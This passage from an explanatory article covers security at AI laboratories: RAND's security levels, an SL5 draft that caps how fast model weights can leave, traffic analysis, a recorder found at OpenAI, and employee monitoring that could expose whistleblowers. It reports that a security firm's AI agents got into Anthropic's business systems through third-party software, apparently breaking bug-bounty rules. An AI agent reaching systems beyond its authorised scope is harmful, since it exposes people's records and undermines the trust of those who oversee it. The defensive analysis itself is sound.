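No public study seems to have tested traffic analysis on a laboratory's own network, so the first three rows are extrapolations. A surge of data between two sites could come from a training run, a backup or preparation for a release, and nobody has published an error rate for telling these apart. Keystroke timing can reveal some of what people type, but none of the studies described earlier tried to recover source code or research notes.

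### RAND's five security levels

The best-known public guidance for laboratories is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND. It covers 38 attack methods, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. It also defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

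| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but more access |
| 4 | Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
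| 5 | Top state agency, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A level 4 system can "likely" stop most operations of that kind, while the definition of level 5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system can do this.

Attackers at levels 4 and 5 can also intercept communications infrastructure, which someone would need to do to watch traffic between a laboratory's sites. Watching one researcher's traffic takes much less access, since whoever runs a hotel's Wi-Fi can do it. The levels match defences to attackers, based largely on expert judgement, and don't give a measured probability that an attack will fail.

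### Secrets small enough to overhear

In July 2026, RAND extended this framework to algorithmic insights, its term for the methods and know-how behind better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on the views of 20 experts. Several said that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which today's language models rely on, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

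The threat from side channels also depends on the size of the secret. The side channels in the RAND report are mostly physical, such as electromagnetic emissions, sound and light from equipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it impractical to steal a full set of weights this way because there is too much data. They think small secrets are more feasible to steal, particularly the keys and passwords that protect larger ones.

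None of the 44 attack methods in the report is traffic analysis by name. The closest is wiretapping, including on office network cables and the internet backbone, but the report describes it as a way to get at the data people send. The report also says outsiders may be able to work out part of a new model's design from its answers and response times. The response times are a timing leak, but any customer could observe them. The report says its list is not exhaustive, so the omission of traffic analysis doesn't mean it was judged harmless.

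The recommended defences follow this emphasis, with encrypted channels at Level 2 and radio shielding, soundproof rooms and masking noise added at Level 4. Experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that the physical measures were worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential against states. Both groups agreed that the greatest risks come from people, including insiders, spies and employees who talk too freely.

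### Limiting what can leave the building

The most detailed plan for level 5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which a non-profit task force published as a first draft in March. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the draft this doesn't imply endorsement.

The draft requires a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights stay in enclaves whose hardware limits how fast data can leave. The draft leaves the limit open, but an example shows how it would work. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. At 100,000 bits per second, copying it out would take

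8,000,000,000,000 / 100,000 = 80,000,000 seconds,

or about two and a half years. A 2,000-byte description of a new training method would take 0.16 seconds. The cap therefore protects weights even if nobody notices the theft, but it does almost nothing for a good idea.

Laboratories would also use traffic analysis defensively, checking their own traffic for unusual volumes or types of data. This has the same base-rate problem as any other search for rare events.

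The draft requires links between sites to use two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area must also run through hardened, alarmed conduits, even though it is encrypted. Anything too large for the cap must travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media. This rule is meant to prevent theft, but it would also take the largest and most conspicuous transfers off the network.

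The draft's section on communications contains no measure for hiding traffic patterns on these links. The US government catalogue it builds on, NIST SP 800-53, includes one in control SC-8(4), which calls for concealing or randomising communication patterns unless the line has physical safeguards, such as protected conduits. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a later version could add this control. A laboratory that follows the current draft would be well protected against someone tapping a cable near its buildings, but less protected against a company that carries its encrypted traffic over long distances.

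In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed a stricter design for computers that only run finished models. It uses data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction. RAND recommends the design for national security and emergency services because its limited connectivity and fixed software would make it unsuitable for most other work.

### The recorder at OpenAI

Two intrusions became public in October 2026, and neither involved traffic analysis as far as is known.

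On 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The Justice Department says the room regularly hosts discussions of research, product plans and dealings with governments (Kanchwala, 2026, *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*).

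Police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. The complaint alleges that the engineer had no authority to attend meetings in that room, had asked a workplace tool about meeting rooms and executives' locations, and later went in and appeared to look behind the television. It also cites security-camera footage and questions about building a recorder that were sent to a chatbot from an account linked to the engineer's spouse. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. The engineer is presumed innocent unless convicted.

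OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). A recorder in that room would have captured the words themselves before any encryption, which traffic analysis can't do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had listed hidden recorders in conference rooms as a threat about ten weeks before staff found the one at OpenAI.

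### The entry into Anthropic's business systems

Later in October, the security start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral said the agents got in through third-party software and reached salary records and internal messages (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*).

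Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with its models. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed the standards for security research.

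The case shows why an attacker might not bother analyzing encrypted traffic. Internal messages are stored with names and times attached, so someone who gets into the system that stores them obtains both the content and the metadata.

These two cases are little evidence of how often outsiders watch laboratories' traffic. There is no public evidence that anyone has used traffic analysis against an AI laboratory, but such a case would probably not become public, as with journalists' sources.

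### The laboratory as observer

Laboratories can observe traffic on their own networks. If a researcher opens Signal on the office Wi-Fi, the laboratory sees that the device is using Signal and when, as any Wi-Fi operator would. On a phone or laptop that the laboratory manages, monitoring software may be able to read the messages before the app encrypts them.

The RAND guidance would extend this view considerably. At level 2, the laboratory centrally manages every phone and laptop with access to its research. At level 3, software learns each employee's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. At level 4, staff may not share research secrets through any mobile app, even if it is end-to-end encrypted. Those with access to the most sensitive secrets must also disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure. A security team also combines data on building entry, travel and unusual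 meetings with "communication content and metadata".

Laboratories have a reason to monitor employees' encrypted traffic, since an insider could give away years of work in one conversation. But this monitoring would also catch people who speak to regulators or reporters, because a call to an unfamiliar outside number looks the same in the records whether the employee is selling a secret, reporting a danger or looking for another job.

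Most alarms would also be false. Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees, five of whom are leaking secrets, and its software flags 80% of the leakers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag four leakers and about 50 innocent people, a precision of about 7%. If the security team then looked through the messages and contacts of everyone flagged, it might well find a whistleblower it had not been looking for.

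Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call for ways to report security concerns without fear of reprisal, starting at level 2. These protect people only if the laboratory keeps its promise not to retaliate, because it also runs the monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the monitoring they propose is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, naming California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

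There seems to be no public case of an AI laboratory identifying a whistleblower from network metadata. The closest precedent is the use of WhatsApp's tracking to investigate leaks inside Facebook, now Meta, which also develops AI models.

An employee who contacts a regulator from a personal phone on mobile data keeps the conversation off the employer's network, and much the same protections apply as for journalists' sources. This is harder at the highest security levels. The task force's draft bans wireless devices from secure areas, and RAND's level 5 includes travel restrictions and possibly on-site housing, partly to allow more continuous oversight. If the laboratory also provided the internet connection there, it could observe its researchers' traffic at home as well as at work.
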